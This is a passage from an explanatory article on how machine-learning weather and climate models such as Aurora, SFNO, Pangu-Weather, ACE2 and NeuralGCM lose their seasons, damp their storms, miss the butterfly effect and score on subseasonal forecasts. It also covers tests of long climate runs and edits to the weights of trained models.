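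Real weather maps contain other clues to the season, but using them barely lowers the network's training error. If its typical error is 1 °C per step, missing a trend of 0.04 °C raises the RMSE by less than 0.1 percent. Over half a year, however, the missed trend adds up to 20 °C.

Lehmann and colleagues tested the role of the date in three ways:

- They trained the small version of Aurora without the date. As mentioned earlier, it lost its seasons but didn't blow up.
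- They ran a trained model with the date held fixed. It also drifted to a state with no seasonal cycle.
- They started Aurora and AIFS from a real January atmosphere but labelled it 1 June. Within days, temperatures in East Asia had moved to June values, and from then on they followed the shifted calendar.

The speed of that last change fits the earlier linear example, in which each step keeps 0.9 of a departure from climatology. January weather labelled as June is a very large cold anomaly. If it starts at 20 °C below normal, 5.6 °C remains after three days and 0.3 °C after ten. Real June sunlight would take much longer to warm the winter oceans and melt the snow. The models seem to have learned which temperatures belong to a date more than how sunlight produces them. Because a model is given the date at every step, years of correct seasons are weak evidence that it has learned the physics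 behind them.

The evidence for Pangu-Weather itself is indirect, because Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain it with the date. A missing date would explain why the seasons stop, but it doesn't obviously explain why the run ends up 8 °C too cold, so some other error probably contributes.

### Networks that have the date and still lose their seasons

Supplying the date isn't enough to preserve the seasons. In their standard form, the small Aurora and SFNO models kept their seasons near the surface for four years, but they lost them when Lehmann and colleagues removed their skip connections. A skip connection carries a signal from an early part of the network to a later one, bypassing the layers in between. SFNO has one from its input to its output, and Aurora has two deeper inside the network.

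Without these connections, the error on held-out data rose by only about 5 percent in SFNO and 11 percent in Aurora, but the near-surface temperature lost its seasonal cycle after 78 days in SFNO and after 8 days in Aurora. A developer who compared only short-range errors would have seen a slightly worse model and missed the larger fault.

At least one aspect of the model's size also matters. The researchers trained four versions of the small Aurora that differed in depth (the number of layers) and width (how many numbers the network uses to describe each patch of the map).

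| Version | Parameters | Near-surface seasons lost after |
|---|---|---|
| Wide and deep | 113 million | not within four years |
| Wide and shallow | 83 million | not within four years |
| Narrow and deep | 28 million | 67 days |
| Narrow and shallow | 21 million | 180 days |

Both narrow versions failed, and the smaller one lasted longer, so parameter count alone doesn't decide the outcome. One sentence in the paper describes the surviving reduced model as narrow, but the results table and the conclusion both indicate that width matters. Above that threshold, extra size brought little benefit. The standard small Aurora reproduced the average seasonal cycle about as accurately as the full model, which has more than ten times as many parameters.

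Longer steps seemed to help preserve the seasonal cycle. Both versions with 24-hour steps kept it in all nine variables for four years. The six-hour versions lost it in the 100 hPa temperature, after 101 days on the quarter-degree grid and 145 days on the 1.5-degree grid. This may be because the seasonal trend is four times as large over a 24-hour step as over a six-hour one, so it contributes more to the training loss.

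The researchers also tracked the seasonal error during training by running saved versions of the model. The error generally fell, but it could differ considerably between consecutive versions. The one-step error fell steadily and was only moderately correlated with the seasonal error. Training optimises the forecast for the next few hours, so a good seasonal cycle is a by-product.

Chance also affects stability. Gallusser, Hentschel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design Choices for Autoregressive Deep Learning Climate Models*, trained coarse versions of FourCastNet, SFNO and a transformer called ClimaX, and ran them for up to ten simulated years. SFNO was the least sensitive to training choices, but all three designs could become unstable depending on the random starting point of training and the choice of variables. The gap between 67 and 180 days in the narrow Auroras could therefore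 be due to chance, though the gap between 8 days and more than four years, with and without skip connections, is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Why a single map misleads

In *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, Keisler (2022) reported that an early graph network produced stable forecasts for about six days. After that, hexagonal patterns began to form, apparently from the network's internal mesh, and the fields grew smoother. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite the same model as an example of excessive smoothing that ends in a saturated atmosphere, with nothing left to smooth, after 100 days. Keisler's paper doesn't describe a run of that length, so the claim rests on the later account. If it is right, this is another case in which including the date didn't prevent a collapse, since the model received both the day of the year and the incoming sunlight.

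An atmosphere that smooth would look wrong on any map, but other faults appear only in averages. In the ten-year runs by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, single maps from Pangu-Weather and SFNO (which they call FourCastNet v2) could look realistic. Pangu-Weather's false winds above the equator and SFNO's polar errors became clear only when the researchers averaged the eastward wind at 250 hPa (about 10 km up) and the 500 hPa height over the ten years and around each circle of latitude.

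One map can't reveal such an error. Suppose, for example, that the wind at some point is 5 metres per second too strong on average and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 8 metres per second. On any one day, an extra 5 metres per second is within the normal variation. The average of 100 independent days has an uncertainty of only 0.8 metres per second, so the same error stands out.

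Wang and colleagues found a related polar fault in SFNO. In winter, the Arctic air at 50 hPa, roughly 20 km up, was 19 to 31 °C too warm, and the ring of strong winds that normally circles the pole had nearly disappeared. Yet SFNO kept the seasonal cycle of global near-surface temperature for ten years. The benchmark by Lehmann and colleagues would not detect this fault directly, because none of its nine variables lies above 100 hPa.

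Even a check of physical consistency can miss a collapse. In a real atmosphere, the vertical distance between two pressure levels is proportional to the average temperature of the air between them, apart from a small effect of humidity. For the layer between 1,000 and 500 hPa, cooling by $\Delta T$ lowers the upper surface by

$$\Delta z = \frac{R}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1000}{500}\right)\Delta T \approx 20\ \text{metres per °C} \times \Delta T,$$

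where $R$ is the gas constant of dry air and $g$ is gravity. Cooling of 8.4 °C should lower the 500 hPa surface by about 170 metres. In Pangu-Weather's second year it was 152 metres too low, which is close. The cold air and the low pressure surfaces fit each other, so the run passes the test although its climate is wrong. Wang and colleagues found it at least as well balanced overall as ERA5.

A run can also fail while its spectrum stays plausible. Karlbauer, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing and Contrasting DLWP Backbones on Navier-Stokes and Atmospheric Dynamics*, trained several network designs on a very coarse grid and ran the most promising ones for 50 years. One graph network still had a plausible spectrum at the end, with the right amount of detail at every scale, but only because it behaved like persistence, a forecast that repeats the starting weather.

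### Counting the storms

Checking whether a run still produces changing weather requires comparing maps from different days. Wang and colleagues measured the variance of the 500 hPa height on time scales of two to six days, poleward of 30 degrees. Passing highs and lows cause most of this variance, so it would be zero in a run that had frozen or faded completely to climatology. The table gives this storm variance in the second year of runs from four start dates, as a percentage of ERA5's.

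| Model | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| SFNO | 82% | 80% |
| Aurora | 68% | 73% |
| AIFS | 49% | 5% |

None of these runs blew up, which Wang and colleagues define as reaching infinite or undefined values. In AIFS, however, the travelling storms of the Southern Hemisphere had almost vanished, so by the definition used here the run had collapsed in that hemisphere.

SFNO and Aurora are less extreme. Both kept their seasons but had weaker storms than the real atmosphere. Aurora's northern figure was almost the same in both years (67 and 68 percent), which suggests the loss had levelled off, but its southern figure fell from 96 to 73 percent. The variance ratio of Lehmann and colleagues can't detect this kind of weakening, because the weakening makes $V$ smaller.

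### Does a stable model replay its training data?

A model might stay stable over a long run, with realistic weather and correct seasons, by replaying an old year from its training data. ERA5 contains four decades of training weather, and a large network could have memorised parts of it.

Lehmann and colleagues tested Aurora and SFNO for this. They first started five runs from different fields of pure random noise. The noise had the right overall average and spread for each variable but no geographic pattern, not even the contrast between the equator and the poles. Both models turned it into realistic weather, whereas AIFS and GraphCast produced only unstructured noise.

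All five runs stayed different from one another, whereas they should have ended up in the same sequence if the models had memorised one. At the surface, the spread between Aurora's runs was comparable to the standard deviation of the training data, and higher up it was about a third as large. SFNO's spread was of the same order. The smaller spread higher up could mean that the runs vary less than real weather. Alternatively, the training data's standard deviation may include differences between seasons, which runs on the same calendar can't show.

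Five different runs could still be replays of five different years, so the researchers also searched for copies. For each state in a one-year run, they looked through the training years 1979 to 2019 for the most similar real states within ten calendar days of the same date. Let $d_1$ be the distance to the closest match and $d_2$ the distance to the second closest. A copied state should be far closer to its original than to anything else, so they counted a state as memorised if

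$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} \le 0.5.$$

The ratio stayed close to 1 all year for both models, so no single day in the record was a much better match than the next best. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the models generalise instead of memorising.

The test is good at finding exact copies, for which the ratio would be zero, but less good at finding blurred ones. If a model replayed an old sequence, the second-closest match would often be a neighbouring day of that sequence. If the copy's error is as large as the difference between those two days, and unrelated to it, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the test misses the copy. Ratios close to 1 are harder to explain this way, though a very blurred copy could still produce them.

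The distance is also calculated over the whole globe. A model could reuse a past storm over the Atlantic and combine it with a different day's weather over Asia, and a search for global matches would miss it. Lehmann and colleagues have good evidence that Aurora and SFNO don't replay whole years, but much less evidence about how original the weather is in any one region.

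## How far ahead a forecast still depends on today's weather

Aurora's two-year runs keep producing realistic storms, but after the first few weeks those storms are unrelated to the weather on the day the run began. The atmosphere amplifies any error in the starting state, so even a more stable network would not raise the limit of about 15 days on day-to-day forecasts.

### Ordinary chaos and the "real" butterfly effect

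In ordinary chaos, small errors double at a fixed rate. If an error of size $\delta_0$ doubles every $T$ days, it reaches size $\Delta$ after

$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

With a doubling time of two days, an error that starts at a thousandth of the weather's normal variability takes 20 days to grow as large as that variability. If it starts at a millionth, it takes 40 days. Better observations would always extend the range of a forecast, in principle without limit.

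The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, which better observations can't remove. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the smaller ones change faster. An error in a single thundercloud spoils the forecast of that cloud within an hour or so. The error then spreads to the surrounding cluster of storms, and eventually to the low-pressure system that contains the cluster. Each stage takes longer than the one before. Observing finer detail adds a stage at the start, but each stage added this way extends the forecast by less than the last.

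Suppose an error needs five days to spread from features 2,500 km across to features 5,000 km across. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz considered, this time varies with the two-thirds power of the size, so halving the size multiplies it by $2^{-2/3}$, or 0.63. Even with infinitely many stages, the total is finite:

$$5\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \ldots) = \frac{5}{1-0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}.$$

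| Largest features with errors at the start | Time until the error reaches 5,000 km |
|---|---|
| 2,500 km | 5.0 days |
| 625 km | 10.1 days |
| 5 km | 13.4 days |
| 5 m | 13.5 days |

Reducing the spacing between observations from 5 km to 5 m would take an impractical number of instruments and extend the forecast by about three hours. These figures are only illustrative, because the real atmosphere follows the two-thirds rule only below a few hundred kilometres. At larger scales the stages shorten less, but their sum is still finite.

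Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. In an ensemble, the smaller the starting differences, the higher their growth rate at first. Researchers still debate how much this matters in practice, partly because today's starting states also contain large-scale errors, which don't have to grow from the scale of thunderclouds first.

### Tiny errors grow too slowly in learned models

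Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks the real butterfly effect. In a 2026 follow-up, they found the same in models with very different designs and losses, including SFNO, GenCast, Aurora and even the partly physics-based NeuralGCM. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, summarize this work and repeat the test with their own networks.

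One of these was a one-degree network based on Pangu-Weather, with 24-hour steps. The researchers chose 24 starting dates in 2020 and 2021 and made 16 forecasts from each, adding slightly different smooth noise to the starting state for each forecast. They measured how quickly the winds in the 16 forecasts drifted apart and compared this with the drift in ICON, a physics-based model used by the German weather service.

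The network and ICON behaved similarly when the starting differences were largest. From the smallest starting differences, ICON's forecasts grew apart by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while the network's grew apart at the same slow rate as they had from the largest.

The network is still chaotic, but its errors follow the first formula above, in which reducing the starting error always extends the forecast. Learned models are therefore a poor tool for measuring the limit of predictability. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Vonich and Hakim on predictability beyond 30 days with machine learning. If tiny errors grow too slowly in the model, such a result may reflect the model more than the atmosphere. This slow growth matters less for everyday forecasts, because the errors in today's starting states are large enough for learned and physics-based ensembles to spread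 at similar rates.

### Twelve networks on two-scale Lorenz 96

To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a two-scale version of Lorenz 96, the equations that Howard and Barnes also used. Eight slow variables represent the large-scale circulation. Each is coupled to 32 fast variables, which represent small-scale processes and change about ten times as quickly.

The researchers trained twelve networks with the same design and squared-error loss, six to predict forwards in time and six to predict backwards. In each group, three networks received only the slow variables and three received all the variables. Each network used a step of 1, 5 or 10 times the time step of the numerical solution.

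The forward network with the coarsest data (slow variables only, longest step) behaved much like a learned weather model. It forecast well, and its tiny errors grew slowly, at a rate that didn't depend on their size. The network with complete data and the shortest step reproduced the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Without the fast variables, even the shortest step didn't reproduce the butterfly effect.

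The Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow exponentially, was about one-eighth as large in the coarse network as in the true equations, so errors took about eight times as long to double.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the coarse network is trained only on the slow variables, without the fast variables that make errors in the slow ones grow quickly in the full system. The network can learn the average effect of the fast variables, but it has no errors in them to amplify. Physics-based models usually improve with a finer grid because they rely less on approximate formulas, but that benefit shrinks as the grid gets finer, partly because the newly added small motions bring their own rapid error growth.

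This may also help explain why learned forecasts work at all. A 1994 estimate said that forecasting from past weather would require about $10^{30}$ years of records, because the method needed a past day almost identical to today. If coarse data describe a smoother system, a network should need far fewer examples. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also credit the way networks fit a smooth function through all the examples instead of looking for the nearest match.

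### Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps

Pangu-Weather's four networks use different step lengths, so they allow a similar test on real weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously instead of mixing them as usual.

Forecasts of the 500 hPa height kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network, but for only 2.0 days with the one-hour network. Error growth, however, became more realistic as the steps got shorter. In the 24-hour and 6-hour networks, the smallest starting differences were still far below the weather's natural variability after three days. In the one-hour network, they grew fastest at the smallest scales, levelled off there first and then spread to larger scales, as Lorenz's argument predicts.

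The trade-off fits the Lorenz 96 results, but part of it has a simpler explanation. The one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps as a 24-hour network, and each step can add to its errors. Bi and colleagues had already found that its accuracy fell dramatically over a week, and it became unstable in the long runs by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. A network that amplifies its own fine-scale noise would also show differences that start small, grow fast and spread to larger scales.

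Some details suggest that the one-hour network's error growth is not entirely realistic. At the smallest scales, the spread between its forecasts rose to more than twice the variability in ERA5, which is more than unrelated but realistic weather states could produce. In physics-based models, early errors grow most where it rains, but in the one-hour network they didn't necessarily. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the excess spread a warning sign and describe the growth only as "butterfly-like". The drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days therefore can't be attributed to realistic error growth alone.

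### Coarse data or blurring?

Blurring could also explain slow error growth. Two almost identical starting states have almost identical average outcomes, even if the individual outcomes soon diverge, so a network that predicts the average would produce forecasts that stay close together. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject this as the main cause because all twelve Lorenz 96 networks used squared error, and the ones with complete data still showed rapid error growth.

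That argument is weaker than it looks, because when a network is given every variable at the solver's own time step, the present state fully determines the next one. Squared error can't blur the forecast when there is only one possible outcome. The experiment shows that squared error alone doesn't remove the butterfly effect, but averaging could still contribute once the data are coarse. The Pangu-Weather test can't separate the two causes either, because a one-hour forecast also leaves less uncertainty to average over than a 24-hour one.

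Diffusion models provide better evidence because they draw one outcome at a time and keep most of their fine detail, so blurring can't easily explain why the effect is missing in them. GenCast lacked the effect in Selz and Craig's tests, as did a diffusion model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model.

Networks can learn the wrong error growth even from data without the corrections that observations make to a reanalysis such as ERA5. These corrections repeatedly pull the model state back towards the real weather, so one state doesn't follow from the last by physics alone. Some researchers, including Selz and Craig, have suggested that this is why networks trained on such data learn the wrong error growth. But the PlaSim and two-scale Lorenz 96 data contain no such corrections, and networks trained on coarse versions of them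 had the same fault. The corrections in ERA5 might still make it worse.

The coarse-data explanation also accounts for why some networks can predict the past from the present, even though physical equations run backwards fail almost at once. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained such networks, and on ERA5 they stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecasts. The equations fail because friction and mixing, which normally smooth out small differences, amplify them when run backwards. On Lorenz 96, the backward network with complete data also blew up.

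Training on more years of the same data is unlikely to extend this limit. Howard and Barnes's diffusion model had almost no skill on the simpler, one-scale Lorenz 96 at the equivalent of 15 days ahead, however much data it was trained on. Yet their sea-level model beat climatology at single tide gauges twelve weeks ahead, though by less than at shorter lead times. The ocean changes slowly, so its state today still affects sea level months later.

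### Shifted odds for weeks three and four

Slow influences of this kind make forecasts beyond two weeks possible. El Niño, for example, is a warming of the tropical Pacific that alters weather patterns around the world for months. It can make a whole week more likely to be wet, but forecasters can't use it to predict whether a storm will arrive on a given day three weeks ahead. A useful forecast for this range gives probabilities for a weekly average or total, because a daily map would show detail that nobody can predict.

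ECMWF has scored such forecasts in real time since August 2025 in a competition called the AI Weather Quest. Teams forecast temperature and rainfall over land, and sea-level pressure everywhere, for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. They assign a probability to each of five ranges, which are equally likely based on the past 20 years of weather for that place and time of year. For temperature, the ranges run from the coldest fifth to the warmest.

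Let $F_k$ be the forecast probability that the weather falls in one of the lowest $k$ ranges, and let $O_k$ be 1 if it did and 0 if not. The ranked probability score adds up the squared differences, and the skill score (RPSS) compares the total with climatology's:

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k-O_k)^2, \qquad \mathrm{RPSS} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{RPS}_{\text{forecast}}}{\mathrm{RPS}_{\text{climatology}}}.$$

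Climatology gives every range a 20 percent chance. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that a forecast that gives the same chances scores 0, a perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than climatology scores below 0.

Real scores at this range are mostly below 0.1, which is hard to picture. Suppose a forecast tilts the odds towards warmth in equal steps from the coldest fifth to the warmest, and its probabilities are accurate. The tilt then determines the expected score:

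| RPSS | Chance of the coldest fifth | Chance of the warmest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 14% | 26% |
| 0.06 | 11% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 31% |

Real forecasts tilt strongly in some places and weeks and not at all in others, so an average score of 0.03 can include a few much more informative forecasts. Even a modest tilt can change a decision. If extra cooling capacity costs a power company 1 million euros and prevents a loss of 4 million in a very hot week, it pays off on average when the chance of such a week exceeds 25 percent. The climatological chance is too low to justify the expense, but a forecast of 29 percent would justify it.

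### What Microsoft's correction improved

The best-known recent result at this range comes from researchers at Microsoft and several universities. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes their two-part method for correcting the output of existing models. One part uses a model's past forecasts to learn its typical errors for each place and date, and the other blends the forecast with recent observations and climatology. The final probabilities are the average of the two.

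They tested it on three systems: ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, AIFS-SUBS, and PoET, a neural network that already corrects the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF also routinely adjusts its ensemble by comparing each forecast with the model's past forecasts, so the first two rows below start from that adjusted version. The test years differ, so the starting scores aren't comparable between systems.

| System and test years | Variable | RPSS before | Improvement |
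|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based, 2016–2024 | Temperature | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% |
| ECMWF physics-based, 2016–2024 | Pressure | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% |
| PoET, 2024 | Temperature | 0.16–0.19 | 5–7% |
| PoET, 2024 | Pressure | 0.08–0.10 | 15–23% |
| PoET, 2024 | Rainfall | 0.03–0.04 | 68–98% |
| AIFS-SUBS, 2025 | Average of all three | 0.03 | about 100% |

ECMWF's adjusted ensemble scored close to zero for rainfall, and the new method made it consistently better than climatology. The doubled score for AIFS-SUBS is a real improvement, but the original score was very small. In the example above, doubling the score would raise the chance of the warmest fifth from 26 to 29 percent.

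The blending part alone did significantly better than ECMWF's usual adjustment in five of the six combinations of variable and week. Mixing in climatology pulls overconfident probabilities back towards 20 percent, much as damping lowers the squared error of a single forecast. The gain probably comes partly from this correction and partly from information in the recent observations.

When the paper appeared in *Nature* in October 2026, press coverage claimed more than its results supported. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, wrote that the method doubled the accuracy of a gold-standard model and beat climatology at this range for the first time. But the doubling was for AIFS-SUBS, and ECMWF's adjusted physics-based forecasts of temperature and pressure already beat climatology. The scores also stop at day 32, ten days short of six weeks.

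The forecasts described in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) give odds for a weekly average or total, while Lorenz's limit applies to the state of the atmosphere at a given moment. The result therefore doesn't challenge 50 years of chaos theory, contrary to Paul's claim.

Guan and colleagues also trained the method to predict extremes. For weeks among the warmest 5 percent, it raised a similar skill score of 0.07 by 51 percent. In areas hit by floods between 2016 and 2026, the raw ensemble scored 0.04 to 0.06 for extreme rainfall. The method raised that score by 76 to 92 percent, whereas ECMWF's usual adjustment cut it to almost zero. The flood test is weaker evidence, because it covers only places and weeks where a flood occurred and so misses most false alarms.

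### The AI Weather Quest so far

Microsoft's team entered MicroDuet, which combines the team's corrected ECMWF and PoET forecasts. In the first season, September to November 2025, MicroDuet ranked first for every variable in both weeks. Its rainfall scores were 0.06 to 0.07, while the adjusted physics-based forecasts from all six national and international centres in the comparison scored below zero.

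MicroDuet also had the best average score from December to February. Seven of the 18 teams that submitted forecasts every week beat climatology, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). The seven, listed in ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed*, include ECMWF's own AIFS team and a joint team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University.

Lu Peng at the Jiangsu Climate Center made LP, one of the seven. It came second for the earlier week and third for the later one without training a network. Peng calculated probabilities from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, once relative to the model's own past forecasts and once relative to ERA5, and blended the two. For temperature and pressure, the ERA5 version also subtracted the model's average error over recent weeks. The table uses RPSS to compare the result with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

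| Variable | ECMWF, days 19–25 | LP, days 19–25 | ECMWF, days 26–32 | LP, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Pressure | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Rainfall | 0.013 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 0.046 |

So simple arithmetic alone improved the rainfall forecasts considerably, though it made the pressure forecasts worse. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) compared the best entry of each type over both seasons in *The AI Weather Quest*. MicroDuet, which depends on a physics-based forecast, significantly beat ECMWF's physics-based model on every variable. The best purely learned model, a version of AIFS, significantly beat it only on rainfall.

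Five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first season, and seven did in the second. Talib and colleagues saw this as a sign that teams were improving their systems. ECMWF's later *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that much of the increase came from new entrants, while the number of skilful established models stayed fairly steady. Skill was particularly high during the El Niño that developed in 2026 and during recent heatwaves, so some of the better scores reflect weather that was easier to predict.

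The top ranking has also changed. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists SBUHybrid, IgnisNeuralis42 and the joint Chinese team as the top scorers who presented their work for March to May 2026. Microsoft's team was not among them.

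## What a stable simulation of many years requires

After the first few weeks, a storm on the wrong date no longer counts as an error. The run should instead produce weather that suits the external conditions $F$, which are sunlight, greenhouse gases and, in many models, sea surface temperature. A weather forecast estimates $p(X_n \mid X_0)$, the probability of a state given the starting state, while a climate simulation estimates $p(X \mid F)$, the probability of a state given the external conditions, regardless of the weather on the first day.

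Take some statistic $g$, such as the July temperature in Paris. Its climate value, and its response to a change $\Delta F$ in the outside conditions, are

$$C(F) = E[g(X) \mid F], \qquad \Delta C = C(F+\Delta F) - C(F).$$

A run under the conditions of the past 40 years tests $C(F)$, the climate under a given forcing $F$. A projection for 2060 also depends on $\Delta C$, the change in climate when the forcing changes, and a model that gets $C(F)$ right for the past can still get $\Delta C$ wrong.

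### Six tests

No single test is enough, because each can miss a fault that another would catch.

| Test | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | Steady errors that daily weather hides | A run frozen at the right average |
| Seasons | A seasonal cycle that fades or stops | Storms that are too weak |
| Variability | Frozen or muted weather | The right amount of change in the wrong places |
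| Energy spectrum | Blurring and excess fine detail | An atmosphere that is too warm or too cold |
| Extremes | Heat and cold that are too mild or too rare | Faults in ordinary weather |
| Response to warming | A realistic past climate produced for the wrong reason | Errors shared with the physics-based reference |

A realistic global average temperature doesn't show that a simulation has kept its detail. *Advanced long-term earth system forecasting by learning the small-scale nature* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-year run of Triton, a network that processes the weather on several grids from fine to coarse. The run's global average temperature followed the real seasonal cycle of 2018, but Lehmann and colleagues note that Triton's maps become much smoother after several months. Smoothing barely changes the global average because it spreads warmth and cold between neighbouring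 places.

Extremes require the longest runs because they are rare. An event that happens once in ten years on average has a 35 percent chance of not occurring in a ten-year run.

### ACE2: a sea that holds the air in place

*ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI with a one-degree grid and eight layers of air. At each six-hour step, the network receives the current state of the atmosphere, sunlight, sea ice, the CO2 concentration and the observed sea-surface temperature. It predicts the next state, which fixed rules then adjust to conserve the total mass of dry air and balance the moisture budget exactly. Over the ocean, the program replaces the predicted surface temperature with the observed one.

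The overwriting helps to stop errors from building up. Let $\delta_n$ be the temperature error of the air after $n$ steps, let each step add a small error $e$, and let the sea remove a fraction $k$ of the existing error:

$$\delta_{n+1} = (1-k)\,\delta_n + e.$$

The error settles at $e/k$. With $e = 0.001$ °C and $k = 0.02$, it never exceeds 0.05 °C. Without the sea's pull ($k = 0$), the same network would drift by about 1.5 °C a year.

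The developers trained ACE2 on only two steps at a time, or 12 hours, and then ran it for 81 years, from 1940 to 2020. It followed the yearly changes in global temperature closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, while two runs of a physics-based model with the same sea temperatures had an $R^2$ of 0.97. Part of this success comes from the sea temperatures ACE2 was given, since the sea covers most of the planet and the air just above it has nearly the same temperature. This makes global temperature an easier test than temperature over land.

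In another experiment, the team ran the emulator for 1,000 simulated years, or about 1.46 million steps, repeating the average sea temperatures and CO2 of 1990–2020 every year. The simulated climate of the final century was nearly identical to that of the first. In an earlier version of the emulator, the strength of the seasons had changed unrealistically within 100 years.

### DLESyM: a predicted ocean

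DLESyM, a model from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, normally predicts sea temperatures itself instead of receiving observed ones. It has one network for the atmosphere and one for the ocean. According to *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight climate models, the atmosphere network runs for 96 hours over a fixed sea surface, then receives new sea temperatures from the ocean network, and the cycle repeats.

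In this design, drift in the ocean can make the atmosphere drift too. The original DLESyM nevertheless ran for 1,000 years with almost no global drift, according to *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that the default setup of a later release, version 1.0, made the Arctic air 5.8 to 7.1 °C too warm. The release contains several trained ocean networks, and switching to another one removed most of the excess warmth in a one-year test. Switching the atmosphere network made little difference, so the fault was mainly in the ocean network.

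### NeuralGCM: a physics solver with learned parts

Google's NeuralGCM uses a physics solver to move heat and moisture around the globe according to known laws, but a neural network's output feeds into the solver at every step, so the combined model can still fail.

Pantiukhin and colleagues report that 22 of 37 runs with observed sea temperatures on a coarse 2.8-degree grid stayed stable for 40 years. If the risk of failure is the same every year, about 1.3 percent of the remaining runs fail each year, and only 27 percent would last a century. At that rate, 32 percent would fail within 30 years, which agrees with the roughly one third that Watt-Meyer and colleagues give.

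The developers later found that holding global average surface pressure constant made runs more stable. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, used this correction in 37 new runs covering 1980 to 2023 and included all of them in their results.

### LUCIE: small and coarse

*LUCIE* (Guan, Arcomano and colleagues, 2024) describes an emulator at the opposite extreme, with a grid spacing of 3.75 degrees and only five quantities carried from step to step: temperature, humidity, two winds and surface pressure. It trains in 2.4 hours on one GPU, using ten years of ERA5 data or as few as two. The team made 100 versions by slightly altering the network's weights and ran each for 100 simulated years. All remained stable, with realistic long-term averages.

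LUCIE predicts a rate of change and adds it to the previous state. Its developers say this made it considerably more stable. Predicting changes made the small Aurora blow up but not the small SFNO, whose design LUCIE shares, so the effect on stability seems to depend on the network.

LUCIE has no ocean, and sunlight is its only changing input. It therefore has no El Niño, and its temperatures over the equatorial Pacific vary too little from year to year. It also produces extreme temperatures, humidity and winds at the wrong frequency, though it does better for rainfall and surface pressure. Its training data come from a warming world, but its simulated climate never warms, because sunlight repeats every year and no other input could produce a trend.

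### Choosing a version by its long runs

ACE2's and LUCIE's developers also both used simulations of many years, as well as short-range error, to choose which version of the network to keep. During training, LUCIE's developers regularly ran the network for two years and went back to an earlier version if the simulated average temperature had become less accurate. ACE2's developers chose the version that performed best in a simulation of 1940–2000.

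This step matters because the result of training depends a lot on chance. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained four versions of ACE2 on output from a physics-based model, and one was much worse than the others at reproducing differences between years.

The coarse grids probably help too. Among the small Auroras that Lehmann and colleagues trained, the one with the coarser grid and longer time step simulated the seasons most accurately, and its accuracy depended least on when training stopped. But a run can stay bounded on a finer grid, as the full-size Aurora's does at a quarter of a degree.

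### Heat and cold in ten-year runs

Lehmann and colleagues ran ten-year simulations with Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM, starting in January 2021, and looked at temperature extremes in five regions. They counted a hot event whenever a region's highest temperature was in the top tenth of ERA5's climatology, and a cold event whenever its lowest was in the bottom tenth. They compared the first four years with ERA5 for the same period.

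Aurora and DLESyM made both hot and cold events too mild. A model that only lacked recent warming would make hot events too mild and cold events too severe, so the more likely explanation is that temperatures in these two models vary too little. SFNO's hot events were too hot in the three northern regions and too cool in the southern ones, and it made Australia and the Amazon too cold.

None of the three models consistently matched how often extremes occurred, and none was clearly the best. Four years are enough to judge fairly common extremes like these, but not record-breaking ones.

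### Editing the weights of a finished model

Retraining a model that drifts takes data, computing time and expertise. In November 2026, Pantiukhin and colleagues tried a less demanding method, changing a small share of the weights in already trained models. AI agents based on language models ran the experiments and checked one another's work under human supervision.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Remaining problem |
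|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, 1.4-degree version | Breakdown after about four months | Runs of 5 to 11 years | Polar air far too cold in some runs |
| DLESyM 1.0 | Arctic air 5.8–7.1 °C too warm | 0.5–2.0 °C too warm | Less accurate summer humidity over the Sahel |
| Pangu-Weather, 24-hour version | 2.1 °C too cold after 60 days | 0.8 °C too cold | No better than a simple correction in ten-day tests |

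NeuralGCM's learned part was amplifying wind disturbances near the top of the atmosphere. The researchers halved the weights that adjust the wind on the three highest levels and held the average surface pressure constant. Three random changes of the same size to the same weights failed within 110 days, so the choice of weights alone doesn't explain why the edit succeeded.

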